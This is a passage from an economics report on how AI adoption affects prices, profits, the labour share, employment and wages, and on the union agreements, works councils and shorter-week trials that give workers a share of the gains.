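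Customers would fare worse if that competition disappeared. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that buys AI from a single foreign supplier, which can charge for each use, for access, or for both. A charge for each use raises the cost of everything firms make with AI, so prices fall by less, as in the claims office. A charge for access keeps some firms out of the market, leaving customers less choice. If a regulator caps one charge, the supplier raises the other.

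In this model, the supplier usually sets the highest price at which firms will still adopt AI, which depends on what the displaced workers could earn elsewhere. If clerks in the claims office earn $30 an hour, the supplier can charge up to $2,400 for AI that does 80 hours of their copying. If unemployed clerks drive the wage down to $25, it can charge at most $2,000.

Athey and Scott Morton find that expensive AI can hurt the workers it competes with, although an expensive machine normally helps such workers because firms keep more of them. When firms adopt AI, displaced workers crowd into other jobs and push down the pay there. If the supplier charges a lot, the prices of goods made with AI do not fall enough to make up for the lower pay. The economists assume that the supplier's profits leave the country, so the model fits countries that import their AI better than it fits the United States.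 Nobody has yet measured how large these effects are.

### What owners gain

Firms that buy AI have not clearly profited from it. In October 2026 the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo wrote that AI had brought no financial payoff to American companies outside the technology industry, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). But research by Babina and colleagues, which Marciniak summarises, found that American firms that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, though the gains were concentrated among the larger firms. Firms that expect to grow may also invest more in AI, so AI may not have caused all of this growth.

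Whatever AI has contributed, corporate profit margins reached a record 14.9 per cent of national output in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roytburg. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told her that large firms tend to capture the gains early in a technological revolution, while smaller ones struggle with costs. He sees the same concentration now. In the 1990s, cheap software later spread the gains and wages then rose, but he does not think this is certain to happen again.

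A share's price depends on the profits investors expect, and in autumn 2026 they became less optimistic about AI. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip makers' shares had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. A fall like this gives nothing directly to workers or customers. It could mean that AI is worth less than investors had hoped, or that it is worth just as much but competition will pass the benefit to customers.

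Something similar happened to the companies that built America's fibre-optic networks. Marciniak recounts that American telecommunications companies raised their investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002 as firms such as WorldCom and Global Crossing failed. The networks that investors had paid for became part of the later internet, and customers used them for years. A crash in AI would probably leave customers with less, because AI chips go out of date much faster than fibre does.

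Profits also reach some workers through pensions and savings, so it matters who owns the firms. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models households that earn wages and own part of the profits from automation. Automation reduces their long-run consumption if ownership is narrow, machines replace many low-skilled workers, and old equipment quickly becomes obsolete. Households consume more if ownership is broad and the machines raise productivity more. A rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the boundary between these cases. But the cases differ in several assumptions, and Bayraktar describes the first as a stress test, so comparing them doesn't show how much ownership matters by itself.

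### The record-low labour share

The labour share is the part of income that workers receive as pay and benefits. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it was 52.7 per cent in American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A broader Commerce Department measure, which covers the whole economy, was 49.6 per cent in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. One percentage point of American income is about $300 billion a year, or roughly $1,800 for each worker.

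Pay can still rise while the labour share falls. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.4 per cent (first estimated at 2.1) and hourly pay rose 0.7 per cent after inflation. Some of the gap probably comes from higher oil prices, which raised the cost of living more than they raised the prices most American businesses charge.

A falling labour share also doesn't prove that owners have gained. In the hypothetical office, wages were the whole cost of settling claims before the software. If competition passes the entire saving to customers, wages are now $9,600 of the $10,600 cost, or about 91 per cent. The labour share has fallen because the other $1,000 goes to the software supplier, and the owners have gained nothing.

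### Whether AI caused the fall

Daco argues that the productivity gains behind the divergence between pay and profits largely came before the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, cautious hiring by companies that had overexpanded in the pandemic, and spending on equipment. The longer record partly supports him. Productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous twelve years but almost exactly the average since 1947. The labour share was above 60 per cent in 2000, so most of its fall happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

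Other economists think AI has started to affect productivity figures. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that newly revised data showed signs of gains from AI. Imas added that the economist Jason Furman now agreed with Erik Brynjolfsson, who had said so earlier. Apollo's chief economist still saw no such signs in October. Both sides use the same national totals, in which the effect of AI is hard to separate from other changes.

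The size of the AI industry gives a rough limit on its effect so far. Suppose American firms account for half of the world's $200 billion spending on generative AI, and that every dollar removes $2.40 of wages, as in the claims office. Wages would fall by $240 billion, or about 0.8 per cent of national income. This is almost certainly too high, because firms mostly report that AI helps workers with their tasks without replacing them. Even so, it is only a small part of the fall of more than seven percentage points in labour's share of income since 2000. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reach a similar conclusion by a different method, estimating that AI still has a small weight in American production and tends to complement skilled workers and their equipment.

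### Technology or bargaining power

If AI did not cause most of the fall in the labour share, older technology may have. In the standard theory, cheaper machines leave workers' share of income unchanged only if firms' use of machines per worker rises in proportion to the fall in price. Suppose software becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to wages. If firms use about 10 per cent more of it per worker, their spending on software relative to wages stays about the same. If they use 20 per cent more, that spending rises by 8 per cent relative to wages and the labour share falls. On this reasoning, Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) treats a falling labour share as the "surefire marker" that firms are adopting AI agents. But the share was falling for two decades before AI agents existed, so a further fall can't be a reliable sign of their adoption.

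The main rival explanation is that workers lost bargaining power. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue in the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024) that slow wage growth comes from deliberate policy, such as weakening unions and letting the federal minimum wage lose much of its value. They think talk about technology distracts from these policies. The institute is close to the labour movement, but the changes it describes are real. Union membership fell from about a third of American workers in the 1950s to about a tenth now.

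If better machines were shifting income to their owners, output per hour should grow quickly while the labour share falls, whereas the share could fall without such growth if employers were paying workers less of what they produce. From 2007 to 2019 productivity grew slowly, yet the labour share stayed far below its 2000 level, which is easier to explain by weak bargaining power. Automation could still be the cause, because a machine can cut a firm's wage bill while adding nothing to its output, as in Acemoglu's call-centre example.

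Workers' share of income can also fall even if no firm cuts the share it pays in wages. Suppose one kind of firm pays out 70 per cent of its income in wages and another pays 40 per cent, because it is large and very profitable. If the profitable firms grow from 20 to 50 per cent of the economy, workers' average share falls from 64 to 55 per cent. David Autor and colleagues, in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), found that such shifts accounted for much of the decline in workers' share in the United States. Technology may have helped those firms to grow, but so may weak enforcement of competition law.

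Technology and bargaining power are hard to separate because each changes the other. Once the insurer can automate an hour of copying for $12.50, a clerk who asks for a raise has a weaker case, even if the firm never installs the software. If a union wins her the raise, the firm has more reason to install it. Statistics on unions and automation will therefore tend to move together, whichever came first.

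Still, bargaining power matters most in dividing the savings left after the firm pays for the software, as the claims office shows. The software let the firm stop paying $2,400 in wages, and competition among suppliers kept its price at $1,000. The clerks got none of the remaining $1,400, though nothing about the software required this. With a strong union, they could have had all of it without customers paying more than before. Evidence since 2000 suggests that few American workers have had that much bargaining power, and this was true well before AI gave their employers another way to save on wages.

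## Jobs and pay of people whose tasks are automated

When software took over the copying, the claims office could dismiss two of its ten clerks or keep them all and settle more claims. Both bargaining power and demand influence that choice. If a firm can sell more, it has work for the people whose tasks it has automated. Otherwise, it has fewer hours of work to share out, however strong its union.

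### Why some trades shrink and others grow

Suppose the translators in a small country spend 4,000 hours a week on 2,000 documents, and AI cuts the time for each from two hours to 90 minutes. If demand stayed the same, the work would take 3,000 hours, a quarter less. But the price of a document also falls from $60 to $45, and some customers who used to leave their manuals untranslated now order translations. If customers order a third more documents, translators work 4,000 hours again. If they order twice as many, the trade needs 6,000 hours and has to hire.

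New tasks can also make up for lost ones. Customers might start paying translators to certify that a machine translation of a contract means the same as the original. If that takes 300 hours a week and customers order only a tenth more documents, the translators work 3,600 hours, a tenth fewer than before.

In American cotton weaving, demand at first grew enough to more than make up for the jobs lost to automation. According to the economist James Bessen, machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, but the number of weavers still grew. Each weaver made about fifty times as much cloth, so sales must have grown more than fifty-fold. Sales could grow that much because most people had owned few clothes. In the twentieth century people had enough, and further automation cut the number of jobs.

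Insurance claims are more like cloth in the twentieth century, since making claims cheaper to settle doesn't cause more kitchen fires. One insurer can still grow by taking customers from its rivals, but then the rivals' clerks lose the work.

New work has been important in the long run. David Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But new work has not always kept pace with displacement, and it does not necessarily go to the people who lost their old work. For example, a customer may prefer a bilingual lawyer to a translator for certifying a contract. A trade's total hours can therefore recover even though many of its former members have moved to other work. For those who stay, pay depends largely on whether the remaining tasks need expertise.

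### Robots and lasting losses

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo measured how industrial robots affected American workers between 1990 and 2007. They compared local labour markets whose industries differed in how likely they were to adopt robots, and used robot adoption in Europe to separate the effect of better machines from local conditions. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. The country added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period, which implies a loss of some 400,000 jobs in a working-age population of about 200 million.

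Those figures cover the whole country and account for cheaper goods, which help workers in places without robots. The losses were nearly twice as large where the robots were installed. Car makers bought more of the robots than any other industry, so other problems in car-making towns could have inflated the estimate.

Local averages don't show what happens to the people who lose their jobs. In a 1993 study of Pennsylvania, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed workers who had spent at least six years with a firm and lost their jobs when it shrank. Six years later they still earned about 25 per cent less than they would have otherwise. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that American men who lost a long-held job in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the following decades if unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time, and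 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8 per cent.

A claims clerk earning $1,200 a week would lose about $87,000 by the lower estimate if she were dismissed. The firm saves $36,400 a year for each clerk it dismisses, so its savings would take about two years and five months to equal her loss, or nearly five years if she lost her job in a recession.

Automation usually harms workers less than a mass layoff does. Bessen and colleagues studied Dutch firms from 2000 to 2016 and found that workers already employed when their firm automated lost about 9 per cent of one year's earnings over five years, on an average that includes those who kept their jobs. The loss came from days without work rather than lower hourly pay, and older workers and those who had been with the firm longest lost more.

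### Danish workers with chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, invited 115,000 workers in Denmark to answer a survey about AI in late 2024 and linked about 25,000 replies to official records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation. The respondents worked in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, office clerks, journalists, software developers and teachers.

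Chatbot users earned about 9 per cent more than non-users in the same occupation if their employer encouraged chatbots, and 4 per cent more if not. But they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared changes in earnings and hours after that date, and found no difference between users and non-users. They could rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. When surveyed, 97.7 per cent of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

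The work itself had changed more. Among chatbot users, 85 per cent spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure. About 17 per cent of users had taken on entirely new tasks where their employer promoted chatbots, compared with about 8 per cent where it did not. Roughly two-fifths of the new tasks were producing material with AI, such as drafts and ideas, and about a third were checking its output or making sure people followed the rules. Most of the rest involved fitting chatbots into the workplace. Some of this work is more interesting than what it replaced, but teachers reported having to detect homework written by AI. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten had extra work because of chatbots.

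The lack of any pay rise is puzzling. If a tool makes a worker more productive and any employer could offer it, she should be able to ask for more money or find an employer who will pay it. Rigid pay scales do not explain this, because most of these workers negotiate their pay every year, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no larger effect on pay among software developers and marketers, whose pay is flexible, than among teachers. They suggest that workers may accept the same pay in return for easier or more engaging work, or may overestimate the time they save. The first explanation would support the claim that automation relieves tedium, but it fits poorly with the finding that few people used any of the saved time to rest.

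People who used chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT appeared, especially to become IT support specialists or office clerks. The earnings of chatbot users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. About 3 of those points came from moving into occupations that generally pay better. People often change occupation to earn more, so the 12-point gap doesn't measure AI's effect on pay. A fairer comparison would be with people who changed occupation without using chatbots. Some people may also have taken up chatbots because they were new to the job.

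Everyone in the survey was working in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so comparing chatbot users with non-users misses anyone who had already lost such a job. Humlum and Vestergaard partly solve this by also comparing workplaces. They followed the people each workplace employed before ChatGPT's release, including those who later left, and found no difference in hours between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that did not. The records end in December 2024, before most firms used AI that could finish a long task by itself. The software company that doubled its output, for example, did so in 2025 and 2026.

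### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data on millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

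The 19 per cent is relative to employment of young people in less exposed jobs, so some of the gap can come from growth in those jobs. For example, if their employment had risen from 100 to 110, employment of young people in exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to about 89. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) put the gap at 16 per cent in an earlier version of the paper, with data to September 2025. In that version, the decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does tasks by itself, and was not driven by technology firms.

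In Denmark, the share of jobs held by early-career workers similarly fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from about 8 per cent, Humlum and Vestergaard report. But the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. They could rule out an extra fall of more than a third of a point at these workplaces, which made up 43 per cent of the total, so adoption could explain at most 0.14 points, or less than a quarter of the decline.

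Something else must therefore account for most of the Danish fall. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest a weaker economy, or firms that stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. In the second case AI would still be responsible, even if those firms had not adopted it. Their method would also miss jobs that disappear because customers use AI. If a shop writes its own advertisements with a chatbot, the agency that used to write them needs fewer juniors, whether or not the agency uses chatbots. About 41 per cent of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had still tried them at work, which makes the comparison less clear.

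In the American study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also hesitate to blame AI for the whole gap. They call their findings descriptive, not causal, and acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they control for education, that it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and that some of the trends began before generative AI. Some economists think the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 is a better explanation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring.

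In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US government's household survey for June, July and August 2026 and found that unemployment among recent graduates had not jumped compared with earlier summers. It also had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The conclusion was the same when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

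Both findings can be true. A graduate who would have become a programmer may be working in a restaurant instead, so she is missing from the payroll of the exposed occupation but is not unemployed. A household survey also includes few recent graduates, so it can easily miss a small change.

The wider American job market was improving in the autumn of 2026. Berger (2026) reported in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that new claims for unemployment benefits had been below 200,000, a very low level, for two weeks running, and that job advertisements on the website Indeed were higher than a year earlier for the first time in almost four years. Two months later, Irwin and Brown (2026) suggested in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment.

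*AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey in which the polling company YouGov asked 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026 whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3 per cent said yes. Twice as many said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion. The job-loss figure covers only jobs that people already had, so it is a poor guide to how AI affects 22-year-olds whose first job a firm decided not to advertise, and who cannot trace the missing job to a particular machine.

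### Pay in exposed occupations

The reports in September 2026 that AI may be holding back American wages rest largely on one study. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, scored 321 occupations by the share of their tasks that people had done with Anthropic's AI tools. They compared occupations that scored at least a half with the others between 2015 and 2025. After 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly in the high-scoring occupations than in the others. The gap was 10.7 points in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and was not significant in the highest-paid quarter.

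Edlich and Slok, who work at the investment firm Apollo, found no significant effect on employment and suggest that firms are capturing AI's gains by paying workers less. But their employment estimate is too imprecise to support this, since it is compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth. They put the lost pay at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The total is about 0.1% of national income, so even if firms kept all of it, their total profits would barely change.

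Only 11 occupations count as highly exposed, according to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's report. Dividing them into four pay groups leaves only a few in each, which probably explains some strange results, such as in the second-lowest pay group, where employment in the exposed occupations appears to have fallen by about 40 per cent relative to the others. The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines three years of survey answers into each year's wage figures and warns that they are less useful for comparisons over time.

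The economist Ben Zipperer told CNBC that the sample was too small to be convincing. He added that if AI makes software cheaper, firms can spend the savings elsewhere and raise other people's pay, so part of the gap may come from other workers' gains rather than exposed workers' losses. Acemoglu also saw no convincing evidence that AI had affected the wages of any industry or group, but he expects it to eventually affect American workers' pay more than the number of jobs.

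A more careful study, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), also found lower pay. It compared jobs at the 90th percentile of exposure with jobs at the 10th, in industries such as finance, information and professional services. Relative to the less exposed jobs, median hourly pay in the more exposed jobs had fallen 4.9 per cent by 2025, and by mid-2026 advertised pay had fallen 8.7 per cent and estimated starting pay 10.8 per cent. The study found no change in employment. Because it compared jobs within the same firm and allowed for remote work, neither a bad year for technology companies nor the decline of working from home can easily explain the fall in relative pay.

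Junior jobs lost most, at about 7.5 per cent, including junior jobs held by people over 40. Senior jobs showed no significant change.

The share of exposed workers who went straight from one employer to another each year also fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, although the share out of work for long did not rise. Azar and colleagues also found that exposed workers had become less likely to leave an employer that paid badly. Monopsony power is an employer's ability to pay less without losing staff, and it grows when other employers stop hiring.

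These results and the Danish ones come from different comparisons, which may be why they seem to conflict. Suppose cheap AI lowers the pay of all translators by 5 per cent, whether they use it or not. Comparing translators who use AI with those who don't will show no effect, while comparing translators with plumbers will show the 5 per cent fall. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this and found that the 11 occupations they studied had kept their share of all Danish hours and earnings, about a fifth. That is good evidence that AI had not had this kind of effect in Denmark by the end of 2024, though it could have since.

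A second conflict concerns pay. In their 2025 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted mostly by employing fewer young people, not by paying them less. They used payroll records of people already in work, whose pay changes slowly. Azar and colleagues relied mainly on pay for new positions, which a data company partly estimates from job advertisements and salary websites. An employer can offer new recruits less without cutting current employees' pay, so both could be right about different people.

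### When careless work becomes cheap

A worker can keep all her tasks and still end up with a worse job. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a firm that can see whether work turned out well but not how hard the worker tried. In the model, a good job pays for care and judgement. A bad job has a narrower role, requires only satisfactory work and pays accordingly.

Suppose a correct report earns a firm $100 and a wrong one earns nothing. A writer who works carefully always gets the report right, and one who works carelessly gets it right three times out of four. The writer values the effort of careful work at $30 and of careless work at $20. If the firm pays her $40 for each correct report, careful work leaves her with $10 after subtracting her effort. Careless work brings in $30 on average, which also leaves her with $10, so $40 is just enough to make care worthwhile.

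Now AI cuts the effort of careless work to $12, but the effort of careful work only to $28, because checking every figure still takes attention. At $40 a report, she nets $18 if she is careless and only $12 if she is careful. To keep her careful, the firm would have to pay $64. It does better to accept careless reports and pay $17, just enough to keep her from leaving for another option worth $5 to her.

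| Arrangement | Average pay per report | Firm's average profit | What the writer is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work, no AI | $40 | $60 | $10 |
| Careless work, no AI | $25 | $50 | $5 |
| Careful work with AI | $64 | $36 | $36 |
| Careless work with AI | $17 | $58 | $5 |

With AI, the firm switches from careful to careless work and makes $58 instead of $60, while the writer is left with half of what she had. Both lose even though AI makes all of the work easier. If the writer can use AI secretly, the firm cannot prevent these losses by declining to buy it, since it would be paying $40 to someone who no longer has a reason to be careful.

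The result depends on AI helping careless workers more than careful ones. Fahn and colleagues cite experiments in which AI helped the worst performers most, which suggests this may be true, but poor performers are not necessarily careless. Employers also have other ways to encourage care, such as promotions or software that checks the work and shows who tried. If AI becomes accurate enough that careless reports are right 95 per cent of the time, the firm stops losing and makes $78 on each report. The writer still gets $17, because the firm no longer needs to pay extra for care.

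Fahn and colleagues add that bad jobs can spread. When good jobs become less profitable, firms advertise fewer vacancies, which leaves workers with fewer alternatives and makes bad jobs even cheaper to offer. This would lower pay and make job moves rarer, as Azar and colleagues found, but so would an ordinary fall in demand for exposed workers.

### When firms dismiss one another's customers

Layoffs at one firm can reduce sales at others, because people who lose their pay buy less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how this could lead firms to automate more than is good for them. Suppose ten firms sell to the same households, and each can save $21 by using AI that costs $9 for a task that costs $30 in wages. A displaced worker makes up 30 per cent of the lost $30 through a new job or benefits, so their income falls by $21. Workers spend half their income on the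 ten firms' products, so the firms' combined sales fall by $10.50.

The firm that automates loses only a tenth of those sales, or $1.05, so it gains $19.95 from each task, while the ten firms together gain only $10.50. In the model, each further task costs more to hand over to AI, and a firm stops when the cost of adding the next one equals its gain. Ten firms acting separately will therefore automate almost twice as much as they would if they could agree on a limit.

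Foreseeing the lost sales does not solve the problem, because a firm that holds back gives up its own saving and still loses $1.05 for every task a rival automates. Competition makes the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales when there are more firms. A monopoly bears the whole loss, so it does not have this problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automated tasks, $9.45 each in this example, would fully correct the problem.

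Prices are a weak point in this argument. In the basic model, firms sell the same quantity whether people or AI do the work, so when spending falls, prices fall until everything is sold. Buyers then get the same goods for less money, but the model measures workers' income and owners' profits in dollars, so it counts the lower price as a loss to sellers and not as a gain to buyers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the model as deliberately stripped down and say the basic version captures only the effect of lost spending. They find that the problem gets worse if AI also raises output, because each firm then hopes to take sales from its rivals. But higher output also makes goods cheaper, so this finding doesn't settle the question about prices.

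The owners may also spend or invest their savings elsewhere. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that allowing for this does not remove the trap, but workers could find jobs in the industries that receive the money. How bad the trap is therefore depends on how quickly people find new work, as does the cost of a layoff to the person who loses the job.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, as an example of a firm heading into the trap. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion about AI within a year. Seven months later, according to Berger's figures, American layoffs were even lower than in the first half of the year.

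## Agreements and policies that give workers a share

Firms usually share the savings from automation with workers only when a law or agreement obliges them to. Some workers have won a legal say over new technology or a clause in a union contract, and others have tried a shorter week at full pay. Governments can also change the law on unions, wages and hours, or tax the income from machines. The best evidence comes from German factories, where employees have had a say for decades.

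### A say over new machines

Employees in any German workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council to represent them. The council can block a dismissal unless a labour court overrules it, and the employer needs its agreement on working hours and on monitoring staff. It cannot bargain over wages, but it can influence a worker's pay grade. In 2015 about 41 per cent of German workers had a council, mostly in large plants.

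In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) matched production workers in plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with similar workers in plants that had no robots, 17,721 people in all. Where there was a works council, workers in the plants with robots were about 4 percentage points more likely than their matches to be with the same employer three years later. Without a council, they were no more likely to be, and their chance of having any job fell by about one point, or three points for those aged 55 or over.

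Councils did not raise average pay. But robots lowered the pay of routine manual workers in plants without councils and left it roughly unchanged in plants with them, a difference of about 3.5 per cent. Councils improved job security only where firms could easily find replacements, because other firms kept their staff anyway.

Plants with councils had as many robots per worker as plants without them, but a larger share were the fenced-off kind, which tend to be more productive. The share of workers in training was about 5 points higher in plants with councils before the robots were installed and 14.5 points higher during installation. Output per worker was about 12 per cent higher before the robots and 30 per cent higher afterwards. The economists' explanation is that a firm that can't easily dismiss people has little reason to buy a machine that only cuts the wage bill, so it insists on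 one that raises output.

That explanation is plausible but less certain than the findings on jobs. The productivity comparison covers only about 200 plants, and workers choose whether to elect a council, so well-run plants may be more likely to have one. Findeisen and colleagues did not examine whether the robots took over the tedious tasks or made anyone's work more pleasant.

Surveys of council members about AI come closer to that question. Böckler Impuls (2026), a magazine from a foundation with close ties to German unions, reports on surveys of about 3,700 workplaces in 2023 and again in 2025. In private firms that had introduced AI, about a third of councils thought AI had reduced the workload, and half as many thought AI had increased it. More than half of all councils saw no noticeable change. Among private-sector councils in 2025, 5.5 per cent expected AI to cost jobs and 12.5 per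 cent expected it to create them.

*Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?* (Pusch, Kudic and Agyepong, 2026), the source of these figures, found that other digital technologies had increased the workload more often than AI had. But every workplace in the surveys has a council or its public-sector equivalent, so the surveys can't show whether councils made the difference. Council members may also judge too generously the changes they helped to negotiate.

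A promise of consultation seems to matter much less than a legal right. For *Automation from the Worker's Perspective*, Armstrong, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries in January 2024. They described an imaginary technology and told one randomly chosen group that their employer would give it to them. A second group also heard that they could suggest how best to use it, and a third that they would get a bonus if it made them more productive. The promised bonus improved workers' view of the technology, but the chance to give input had no significant effect.

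Amazon sponsored the survey, though the researchers designed it independently. The questionnaire mentioned input, which gives workers much less power than being able to stop a dismissal. The workers may have reasoned that an employer could ignore their suggestions, whereas a bonus would give them money.

### Clauses in union contracts

American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide by the Writers Guild of America for its members, the resulting contract does not ban AI but removes much of the reason for using it to cut writers' pay. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the contract, it could generate a poor draft with AI and pay a writer only $40,000 to fix it. Under the contract, AI is not a writer, so the person who fixes the draft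 counts as the first writer and gets the $100,000.

Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require them to. Of these arrangements, this one comes closest to letting workers choose which tasks to automate. A writer who hates writing plot summaries, for example, could have AI write them and still write the dialogue herself.

The contract protects the pay for each script but not the number of scripts a studio orders. In its summary of the next contract, which began in May 2026, the WGA blames job losses on a contraction of the industry, not on AI. That contract raises most minimum rates by about 11 per cent over four years. Studios must now notify the guild if they license scripts to train commercial AI, and the guild can ask to discuss payment for the writers, but the studios have not agreed to pay. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*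 (Dalton, 2026) reports that actors also won protections against synthetic performers in a four-year deal. More than 90 per cent of voting members approved it, but only about 19 per cent of members voted.

After a three-day strike in October 2024, employers of dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts agreed to raise pay by 62 per cent over six years, which takes the top rate from $39 to $63 an hour. The union's announcement, ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025), also promises "full protections against automation". Fortune (2025) reports more of a compromise, citing an anonymous source who said that full automation was ruled out, but that ports would have more freedom to introduce new technology if they hired workers when they did.

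Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that employers must add one job for each semi-automated crane, including those already in use. The Port of Virginia has 116 and plans to buy 36 more, so the rule would add 152 jobs there. This is still less labour than the port would need without the cranes. In New Jersey the new jobs are in maintaining the equipment, which is probably more varied work than operating it. According to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*, the union also says any new technology needs local negotiations and a 30-day demonstration.

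The contract also returns the container royalties in full. The union first won these payments when shipping containers began to replace dock work, and they are a rare case of workers receiving money directly in return for the use of a machine.

Other workers have since won simpler clauses. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* describes a 2026 contract for seven employees of a bookshop in Washington, D.C., under which AI may enhance their work but not replace it. AFT (2026), a teachers' union, lists an agreement at Eastern Illinois University that rules out layoffs "as a direct result" of generative AI. Under that wording, a university could still leave posts empty when people retire, or blame a layoff on its budget. The health care company Kaiser Permanente has agreed to give unions a say in decisions about AI, according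 to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal*. Some employers resist such terms, and Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) cites an arbitration ruling as a sign of this.

### Shorter weeks at full pay

The shorter week was the best option for the clerks in the claims office but the most expensive for the firm. Trials of the four-day week test whether firms can avoid the extra cost. Sixty-one British organisations with about 2,900 workers tried it for six months in 2022. Staff worked 80 per cent of their usual hours for full pay and agreed to maintain their full output, mostly by cutting meetings and interruptions.

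At the end of the trial, 56 of the 61 organisations chose to continue. Resignations fell by more than half during the trial, and 71 per cent of workers reported less burnout. Average hours fell from 38 a week to 34, about half the promised cut. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 from trials at 141 organisations in six countries. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and mental health improved. There was no comparable change at twelve companies that kept their usual hours. The improvements were largest among people whose hours fell most.

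These results are good evidence that workers like a shorter week, but weaker evidence that firms can adopt one without losing output, because the firms volunteered. A manager who expects output to fall is unlikely to sign up, and a hospital ward or shop can't make up a lost day by cancelling meetings. Workers also knew they might lose their free Fridays after a bad report. If they kept up output by working faster and with less slack, their work became more intense, though many people would accept that in return for a free day.

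Lower turnover can offset part of the cost. If replacing a clerk costs the claims office $5,000, and two fewer clerks leave each year, the firm saves $10,000, which is less than a fifth of the $52,000 a year it pays for the software.

A law shortening the working week would also cover firms that did not volunteer. In 1982 France cut its standard week from 40 hours to 39, and most workers kept their monthly pay. The economists Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz estimated that between 2 and 4 per cent of the affected workers lost their jobs as a result. The change raised hourly labour costs without raising hourly output. A firm whose machines have already raised output per hour, like the claims office, can cut hours without raising its labour costs.

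AI may already be shortening some weeks without any such agreement. Heise's *AI Turbo in Operation* reports that almost three-quarters of companies in a German survey use the time AI saves to reduce overtime backlogs. The companies reported this themselves, and 40 per cent were also considering replacing staff with AI.

### Shared growth from 1947 to 1973

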